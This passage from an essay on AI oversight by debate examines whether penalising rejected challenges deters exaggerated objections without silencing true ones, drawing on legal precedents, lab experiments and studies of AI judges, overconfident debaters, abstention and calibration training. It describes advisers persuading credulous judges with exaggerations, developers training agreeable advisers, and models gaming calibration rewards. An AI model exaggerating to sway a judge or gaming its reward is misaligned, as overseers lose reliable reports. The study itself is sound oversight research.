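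Defenders of penalties can cite that lower success rate as evidence that the full rule kept out weaker claims. Critics can reply that the rule kept out small firms, some of which were surely right. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the fear of losing, because the cap also limited what a winning plaintiff could recover, and more settlements changed the mix of cases that judges saw.

### Delaware's one-sided bylaws

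In May 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a company bylaw that made shareholders pay the company's legal costs if they sued it and didn't succeed. *Fee-Shifting and the SEC* (2014) counts 24 public companies that adopted a similar provision in the next four months. The total had reached 39 by February 2015, the year Delaware's legislature banned such provisions.

These bylaws differed from Florida's rule in three ways that matter for an overseer. A shareholder who won still paid their own costs, so the penalty came with no extra reward. Many provisions also counted a partial victory as a defeat, so a shareholder who sued for $100 million and recovered $40 million might have had to pay the company's lawyers. Directors could usually adopt the bylaw without asking shareholders, so the people most likely to be sued set the penalty for suing, as if A could set B's penalty for accusing it.

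Choi argues in *Fee-Shifting and Shareholder Litigation* that a one-sided rule like this discourages good lawsuits as well as bad ones, whereas a two-sided rule makes good lawsuits more attractive. Suppose a shareholder has an 80% chance of winning 1, and each side's costs are 0.3. The shareholder's expected gain is 0.50 if each side pays its own costs, 0.44 under the one-sided rule, and 0.68 under a two-sided rule. Choi therefore concludes that the legislature should have allowed balanced fee-shifting provisions under judicial supervision instead of banning all fee-shifting provisions.

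The penalty also grew as the case went on. *Fee-Shifting and the SEC* points out that a careless complaint would fail early, before the company had spent much, so the lawyer who filed it would face a modest bill. A better complaint would reach the stage where the two sides exchange documents, when the company's costs could run to several million dollars a year. If it then failed, the lawyer's bill would be far larger. An overseer that charged B for A's costs of replying could make the same mistake of penalizing serious challenges more than silly ones, since serious challenges take longer to answer.

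Delaware didn't allow time to measure any of this, so the warning that the bylaws would bankrupt small law firms, and thereby end many sound lawsuits, remained a prediction. Shareholders had challenged nearly 95% of mergers by 2014 and only 22% in 2015, but the bylaws may have played only a marginal part in that drop. Choi cites evidence of other causes, mainly that companies had begun to require lawsuits to take place in Delaware and that Delaware's judges had grown hostile to settlements that gave shareholders only extra disclosure.

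### Counting silence in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment, researchers know who did wrong, so they can count the people who saw it and kept quiet. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) reports such an experiment with 600 participants at the University of Hamburg. In each round, an employer could profit by breaking a rule at a third party's expense. An employee could report the employer, truthfully or not, and a prosecutor who saw only the report decided whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then dismiss the employee.

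On average, half of the employees were less productive than a replacement would be, so their employers wanted to dismiss them anyway. The other half were more productive, so employers lost money by dismissing them. The experiment varied what an employee had to do to be protected from dismissal.

| When an employee was protected | True reports (less / more productive) | False reports (less / more productive) | Reports investigated |
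|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% |
| After any report | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% |
| Only if an investigation confirmed the report | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% |

The rate of true reports is a percentage of the occasions when the employer had broken the rule, and the rate of false reports is a percentage of the occasions when it hadn't. Without protection, more than a third of the productive employees kept quiet about real misconduct, which is a direct measure of silencing. They had reason to keep quiet, because employers dismissed about 30% of productive employees who made a report and only 1% of those who didn't, even though dismissing them cost the employer money.

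Protecting everyone who reported brought in many more true reports, but false reports rose much more, because a report now saved a less productive employee's job. The share of reports that involved real misconduct fell from 71% to 58%, so prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports. Multiplying the rates in the table gives a rough estimate of the net effect. Without protection, misconduct led to a report and an investigation about 71% of the time if the employee was less productive and 60% if more productive. With protection for any report, the figures were about 63% and 58%. The extra true reports did no good overall, and employers broke the rule at least as often as before.

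Protection that applied only if a report was confirmed did better on both counts. Compared with no protection, true reports rose by 16 percentage points in each group, and false reports didn't rise. The corresponding chances of an investigation were about 73% and 63%. This is a reason for an overseer to protect only true challenges, which it can do only if it can find out which ones are true.

Mechtenberg and colleagues also tested what happens when investigations are less reliable and miss real misconduct 30% of the time. Truthful reporting fell slightly, to 86% and 76%, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Employers, the accused party, responded more strongly. The share who broke the rule rose from 20% to 32% when the employee was less productive, and from 46% to 65% when the employee was more productive. This suggests that an unreliable judge may encourage misconduct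 by A before it noticeably discourages B from making true challenges.

None of these versions fined anyone for a false report, so the experiment doesn't test penalties for rejected challenges. True and false reports both carried a risk of dismissal, which is closer to a penalty for reporting at all. The participants were also mostly students playing for small sums.

When any report protected an employee from dismissal, 10 of the 44 people observed as productive employees with an innocent employer made false reports every time. They were noticeably more averse to risk than the 16 who never did. They were unlikely to be dismissed if they kept quiet, but reporting removed even that danger. Cautious people choose whatever seems safest, which was accusing in this version but is staying silent in most lawsuits.

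Caution had that more familiar effect in an older bargaining experiment. In 1988 Coursey and Stanley had pairs of students divide tokens exchangeable for cash. If a pair couldn't agree, a random draw divided the tokens and the pair lost 40% of their value. Students agreed more often when the loser of the draw bore the whole loss than when the pair shared it. Nobody had private information or reason to be optimistic, so a dislike of risk is the most likely explanation. A cautious B facing a penalty might similarly accept a poor compromise over the maintenance record instead of asking for a ruling.

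### Accusing a patent applicant of withholding evidence

Patent law has a charge that closely resembles B's challenge. Applicants must tell the patent office about material evidence they know of, including prior art (earlier inventions and publications that might show the invention isn't new). A company sued for infringing a patent can argue that the applicant deliberately withheld such evidence, a charge called inequitable conduct. If the charge succeeds, the whole patent becomes unenforceable, including the parts the omission didn't affect.

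That is a very large reward for exposing an omission, and a defendant who was already in court could add the charge at little extra expense. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, cited an estimate that four in five infringement lawsuits included the charge, and complained that lawyers made it routinely as a tactic. It also said that applicants, to avoid being accused of hiding something, gave patent examiners far too many documents, most of them of marginal value. A could overload the flood-defence official with documents for the same reason.

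The omission in the case concerned a patent application for test strips that measure blood sugar. Abbott had told the American patent office that a passage in one of its earlier patents required a membrane over the sensor. It had told the European office something different about the same passage, and it didn't show the American office those statements.

The court changed two things. First, the accuser must now show that the patent office would have refused the patent claim if it had known about the omitted evidence. This test is close to the flood-defence official's definition of "material", and it replaced looser tests under which evidence could count if a reasonable examiner would have thought it important. The court kept an exception for outrageous conduct, such as filing a false sworn statement. Second, the accuser must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, a specific intent to deceive,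 and deceit must be the single most reasonable explanation. Courts had previously let strong evidence that an omission mattered make up for weak evidence that it was deliberate.

The decision made the charge harder to win without adding a fine for accusers who failed. Suppose an overseer also made challenges harder to win, so that B's chance of success fell from 0.20 to 0.04 for its exaggeration about the soil survey and from 0.80 to 0.50 for the maintenance record. If B receives 1 for winning and loses 0.05 in effort either way, the exaggeration would no longer be worth making. B would still raise the maintenance record, with an expected gain of 0.45.

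Under a tougher standard, therefore, B still raises true challenges but the judge wrongly rejects some of them, whereas a penalty can keep B from raising them at all. The immediate harm to the official is the same, but someone can later check how many of the rejected challenges were sound. As four dissenting judges in *Therasense* stressed, a tougher standard may also lead applicants to disclose less, because they have less to fear from the charge.

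Counts of charges made and upheld can't settle that dispute. A higher standard can be expected to reduce the number of charges upheld, whether the missing charges were baseless or merely hard to prove. The counts also leave out applicants who began to withhold more and were never accused. The Therasense case at least shows that it's possible to meet the new standard, because the trial court found inequitable conduct again when it applied that standard in 2012.

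The parallel is imperfect. An accused infringer may owe large damages if it loses, so it will try almost any defence, and it makes the charge years after the patent office decided. B, by contrast, can stay silent, and if it speaks, it does so before the official decides.

### Which causes of silence apply to AI advisers

A model in training has no money to lose, but if operators have to stake money on the advisers they deploy, small operators might hold back true challenges because they can't afford to lose the stake. They would then be in the same position as the small English plaintiffs or the law firms that the Delaware bylaws threatened. The overseer could protect them by capping the stake, though the English evidence suggests that a cap would also bring back some weaker challenges.

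Fear of retaliation applies less directly to an AI adviser, which has no salary to lose, but its developer can lose customers. If the official's staff choose which adviser to renew and find constant challenges tiresome, the developer has a reason to train B to be agreeable. The resulting silence would come from the developer's incentives, which a penalty schedule designed around B's incentives wouldn't change.

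Standard training gives a model little reason to avoid risk, but models also learn from human writing, in which people often hedge and back down. No one knows whether learning from such writing makes models keep quiet about a rival's omissions.

Penalties could silence AI advisers more uniformly than they silence lawyers. Lawyers react differently to the same sanctions, so even under a harsh rule a few stubborn ones will bring an unpopular case. Copies of one model all learned from the same penalties, so if training teaches B that challenges about maintenance records usually fail, every copy may ignore maintenance records in every file. Evidence from lawsuits could therefore make penalties look safer for AI advisers than they are.

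However, an overseer can tell when an AI adviser has withheld a challenge far more easily than a court can tell when a lawyer has. The overseer can take an old plan whose outcome it knows, remove a document it knows to be material, and give the same file to versions of B trained with and without the penalty. If the logs show that both versions opened the document but only the one trained without the penalty made a challenge, the penalty silenced a true challenge. Repeating this over a few hundred files would give an estimate of how often that happens, which the studies of Rule 11, Florida and Delaware lack.

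## Whether judges and AI advisers are accurate enough for penalties to work

A penalty for rejected challenges can separate the maintenance record from the soil survey only if the judge upholds true challenges more often than exaggerated ones and B knows roughly which of its challenges the judge will uphold. The examples so far assumed both, usually with a judge who upholds 80% of true challenges and 20% of exaggerated ones.

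### The workable range of penalties

Suppose an upheld challenge earns B 10, a rejected one loses it a penalty *y*, and making either takes effort worth 2. Let *r* be the chance that the judge upholds a true challenge and *s* the chance that the judge upholds an exaggerated one. B drops the exaggerated challenge if 10*s* − (1 − *s*)*y* − 2 is below zero, and still makes the true one if 10*r* − (1 − *r*)*y* − 2 is above zero. The penalty therefore has to lie between

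(10*s* − 2)/(1 − *s*) and (10*r* − 2)/(1 − *r*)

| True challenges upheld (*r*) | Exaggerated challenges upheld (*s*) | Workable penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.4 to 30 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 7.8 to 30 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.4 to 10 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 7.8 to 10 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | None |

With the first judge in the table, the overseer can choose almost any penalty. With the fourth judge, a penalty of 5 is too low and a penalty of 12 is too high. If *s* equals *r*, the two limits are the same, and no penalty can deter one kind of challenge without the other. If *s* is higher than *r*, perhaps because exaggerations are more compelling, raising the penalty deters true challenges before exaggerated ones.

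Even a penalty inside the range can leave B with little reason to search an archive for omitted evidence. With the first judge and a penalty of 5, B gains 5 on average from a true challenge, but with the fourth judge and a penalty of 9, it gains only 0.4.

Persuasive exaggeration raises *s*, the chance that the judge upholds an exaggeration. Suppose the overseer sets the penalty at 5 when the judge upholds 30% of B's exaggerations, so that B loses 2.5 on average from each one. If B learns to sway the judge 55% of the time, as critics rewarded for persuasion might, it gains 1.25 on average from each one, and the same penalty no longer deters it. Raising the penalty to 8 would restore the deterrent, provided that the judge still upholds 80% of true challenges.

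A bigger reward for upheld challenges wouldn't make it easier to set a workable penalty when the judge is poor. If an upheld challenge earned 100, the workable range for the fourth judge would be about 118 to 145, and the overseer would still have to set the penalty with the same relative precision. Different kinds of dispute can also need different penalties. If the judge upholds 55% of exaggerations about engineering, the penalty for engineering challenges must be at least 7.8. If the same judge upholds only half of the true challenges about old accounts, the penalty for challenges of that kind can't exceed 6.

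An overseer could estimate *r* and *s* by giving the judge true and exaggerated challenges to old plans whose omissions the overseer already understands. About a dozen of each would usually be enough to tell 0.80 from 0.30, but telling 0.60 from 0.55 would take about 1,500 of each. The measurement matters most when the two values are close.

### Judges that check a claim and judges that repeat it

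Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of debaters and judges, and their results give some idea of when a critic's objections make a judge more accurate. On 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, they compared the rulings of judges that heard a critic with the rulings of judges that heard only the solver. Their score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

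They also reviewed transcripts of correct rulings to see whether the judge had worked out the answer itself or relied on what it heard.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, solver only | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
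| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, and the last two changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. With the critic's help, these judges scored within 3 points of the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge mostly repeated the objection. Because these two differences always occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

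General ability poorly predicted whether a critic would help. In every pair, the debater was much better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, even in the two pairs where the critic made no difference. An overseer would therefore need to test B and the judge together.

A judge that just repeats objections is dangerous when penalties depend on its rulings. It would probably uphold a confident challenge over the soil survey about as readily as one over the maintenance record, which would bring *s* close to *r*. The judges that stopped checking in this experiment didn't become less accurate overall, but their critics hadn't been trained to mislead them. Those critics' mistakes were mostly accepting bad answers rather than inventing objections. A critic trained to win could make such a judge far less accurate.

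Further argument made little difference. In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same ruling 94% to 99% of the time whether they heard the whole debate or only the critic's opening statement. In the other two, the critic didn't help in either format, and the gpt-oss judge checked the answer in only 16% of the reviewed rulings when it heard just the opening. Elasky and colleagues measured only rulings, so rebuttals might still help in training, as they seemed to for Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. But an overseer with a credulous judge should probably address that credulity first. The overseer could require the judge to write down its own estimate, with reasons, of how the survey changes the plan's chances before upholding B's challenge.

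### Human judges and AI judges

Replacing the AI judge with a person might help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true statement about a little-known development in science or technology while another copy argued for a false one. They recruited 507 people across all versions of the experiment and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. In the basic version, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When people heard a single adviser instead, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

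That is a real improvement, but guessing would give 50%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found higher human accuracy. Two copies of GPT-4o debated claims about COVID-19, using reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions. Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. AI judges reached 69.8%, about the same as the people, and 78.5% when the researchers gave them human-like personas.

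These accuracies give a rough idea of the penalties each judge could support. If a judge is right 57.6% of the time and errs equally in both directions, *r* is 0.576 and *s* is 0.424. With the same reward of 10 and effort of 2, the ranges are:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Workable penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 3.9 to 8.9 |
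| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence (Carro and colleagues) | 45.8% | 65.3% | 2.3 to 13 |
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 1.4 to 17 |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0 to 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.1 to 28 |
| Gemma 3 4B (Carro and colleagues) | 72.3% | 47.5% | None |

Most of the AI judges look better than the people, but Carro and colleagues think the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models often knew the answer already. A's unpublished soil survey won't be in any model's training data. For disputes like that, the change in accuracy during the debate is a better guide than the final score, and by that measure the AI judges were unreliable. GPT-5.2 improved, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse (possibly by chance), and the debate turned Gemma from a fairly good judge into one that did no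 better than guessing. Newer models will probably judge better, but they may also face more persuasive advisers.

Increasing the number of copies of the same AI judge from three to seven didn't improve accuracy either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 deliberated, a lone dissenter gave in to the majority 25.8% of the time when it was right, but only 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. Forcing these panels to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Deliberation did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five different models, but those judges also had different personas, which may partly explain the gain.

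Human judges' own confidence was more useful. Of the judges who read a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. An overseer could therefore cancel B's reward after any rejection but impose the penalty only when the judge is confident, at least if the judge's confidence has tracked accuracy in earlier cases.

### Advisers who both expect to win

Even a perfect judge can't make a penalty selective if B thinks all its challenges are strong. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested how well AI debaters judge their own chances. Ten models argued over six policy questions in 60 debates of three rounds each. After every speech, each model privately estimated its chance of winning, which the researchers asked it to think of as a bet. Since only one side can win, the two models' estimates should add up to about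 100%.

| Debate | Average confidence after first speech | After last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, told the odds were exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished at least 75% sure of winning. College debaters in an older study were similarly overconfident, putting their chance of winning at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better, though Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger or more capable models were less overconfident.

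Overconfidence affects a penalty differently depending on its kind. If B added 23 percentage points to every estimate, a larger penalty would be enough to correct for it. The exaggerated challenge with a 30% chance would look to B like a 53% chance, so the overseer would need a penalty of at least 7 instead of 1.4, and B would still make its true challenges.

Penalties work much worse if B is equally confident in every challenge. Suppose it thinks each has an 83% chance of succeeding. B then challenges over both the survey and the record if the penalty is below about 37, and makes no challenges if it is larger. With a penalty of 10, B expects to gain 4.6 from the exaggerated challenge but loses 6 on average. B loses a lot to the penalty, and its choices don't improve.

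The models also became more confident as they heard more from the other side. This is a bad sign for rules that let B withdraw a challenge after A's rebuttal, because they rely on B becoming less sure when A has a good answer. But telling the models their true odds helped a good deal, so the overseer could tell B how often the judge has upheld similar challenges.

Overconfidence matters less while B is in training, because training responds to the penalties B receives, not the ones it expects. If B keeps losing 6 on challenges like the one over the survey, it should learn to make fewer of them, even if it would still describe them as strong. But this works only if B can recognise which challenges are like that one.

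### Telling an adviser how sure it must be

The simplest remedy is to state the penalty in B's instructions and let B decide when to speak, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes for question-answering tests. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, for example, guessing is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The paper attributes hallucinations to tests that give no credit for "I don't know". It also reports that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards, so a model may partly lose its ability to judge its own odds.

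The same researchers later tested the idea on stronger models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told the models how much credit they would get for declining to answer. The models declined more often when the stakes were higher, as they should. But at the equivalent of a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

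The models scored higher when they answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. B could similarly work out the survey's effect twice from scratch and stay silent if one calculation put the plan below 0.60 and the other put it above. This would catch careless mistakes but not deliberate exaggeration.

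Smaller models hardly respond to the stated penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. The models barely reacted even when they were given the probability that their answer was right, so an inability to estimate that probability can't fully explain the result. Several larger open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, reacted little more to the required confidence.

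If B makes far fewer challenges after learning of a penalty, an overseer could misread the reason. B may have reacted to the mention of silence as an option rather than to its odds of success. The overseer should vary the penalty and check that B drops its weakest challenges first. The instructed Gemma model in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* did respond to the number it was given, though too cautiously, so models differ in this respect.

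The best current models still guess wrongly quite often. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions. Its score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On Artificial Analysis' current *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra leads with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 43. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 24% wrong and declines most of the rest. Some of those wrong answers may have been sensible guesses, since a guess raises the expected score if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

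### Training an adviser to know when to speak

Training can build the penalty into B's behaviour instead of relying on B to follow an instruction. The usual method gives a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and a fixed loss for a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that this also fixes the confidence threshold above which the model answers. One earlier method, TruthRL, uses a loss of 1 and so teaches a threshold of 50%. Another, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each loss. The 2026 paper offers a method for training one model to follow whatever threshold it is given, and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities.

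A milder approach gives the model a small reward for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. The equivalent for B would be a small reward for examining a file and making no challenge, though too large a reward would teach it not to look for omissions.

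Training a model on a few confidence thresholds doesn't necessarily teach it to follow others. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold of 50% or 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold it hadn't seen in training. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, with the model answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

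A small change to the prompt could also undo the effect of training. At a threshold of 75%, the model trained on two thresholds answered 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 90%. An adviser trained this way might lose its restraint if the official changed the format of a challenge. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better at a threshold it hadn't trained on, so the weakness may not be general.

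### An adviser that learns never to challenge

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that penalties can also train a model to decline every question, even when it could gain points by answering some. This can happen only if answering everything loses points on average, the model can choose to decline, and its tendency to answer partly carries over from one question to another.

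At first, training reduces that shared tendency because most answers lose points. If *p* is the chance that the model answers, each further adjustment is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and about 0.01 when *p* is 1%. Developers usually add a term to the training objective that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same factor weakens that pull. The model therefore gets stuck declining almost every question, including those it can answer.

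The average reward rises towards zero throughout, so the training looks successful. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, within ten training steps the rule made the model stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a larger model eventually recovered, as the theory predicts can happen.

This narrows the range of safe penalties for B. Suppose half of the challenges B could make are true and have an 80% chance of success, and the other half are exaggerated and have a 30% chance. A penalty from 1.4 to 30 should separate the true challenges from the exaggerated ones. But above about 7.8, B loses points on average if it makes every challenge, which meets the first of Che and colleagues' conditions. With three exaggerated challenges for each true one, this happens above about 3.9. An overseer training B from scratch should begin near the bottom of the range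 and watch how often B speaks up about omissions known to be material, since the problem won't show up in the average reward.

The training method can also change the penalty without anyone noticing. In one common method, the model attempts each question several times, and the rewards are rescaled within each group of attempts. Once the model rarely answers, most groups contain at most one answer, and after rescaling only whether that answer gained or lost points matters. A penalty of 4.5, which should require 82% confidence to answer, then acts like a penalty of 1, which requires only 50%.

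Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model always answer during training and state its confidence. It earns points for being right and for stating its confidence accurately. Only after training does the developer apply a threshold, ignoring answers whose stated confidence is too low. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration, and the model answered more questions. Trained this way, B would report every omission it found, with its estimate of the chance that the judge would find the omission material. The official would see only the reports where that estimate was above, say, 60%.

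The points for being right are essential. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training a model, Qwen 3 4B, only on the squared error of its stated confidence. The trained model declined to answer about 94% of questions. In one of the paper's tests, the same reward produced a model that got fewer than 1% of questions right, but whose stated confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, presumably because a model that expects to be wrong can easily predict the result. With a modified reward, Qwen declined about 29% of questions, including 3% of the easy ones and 53% of the hard ones. If the overseer scored B only on its stated odds, B could likewise score very well by reporting worthless omissions and stating odds of zero for each.

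Applying the threshold from outside also depends on having suitable past cases. Moon asked the small open models whether their own answers were correct, adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this kept 46% of answers, of which 71% were correct. At 75%, it kept 17%, of which 82% were correct. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set that included many obscure facts, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than declining every question. Similarly, an overseer who had learned to interpret B's confidence from old flood-defence files would need a set of solved bridge cases before trusting that interpretation on bridges.
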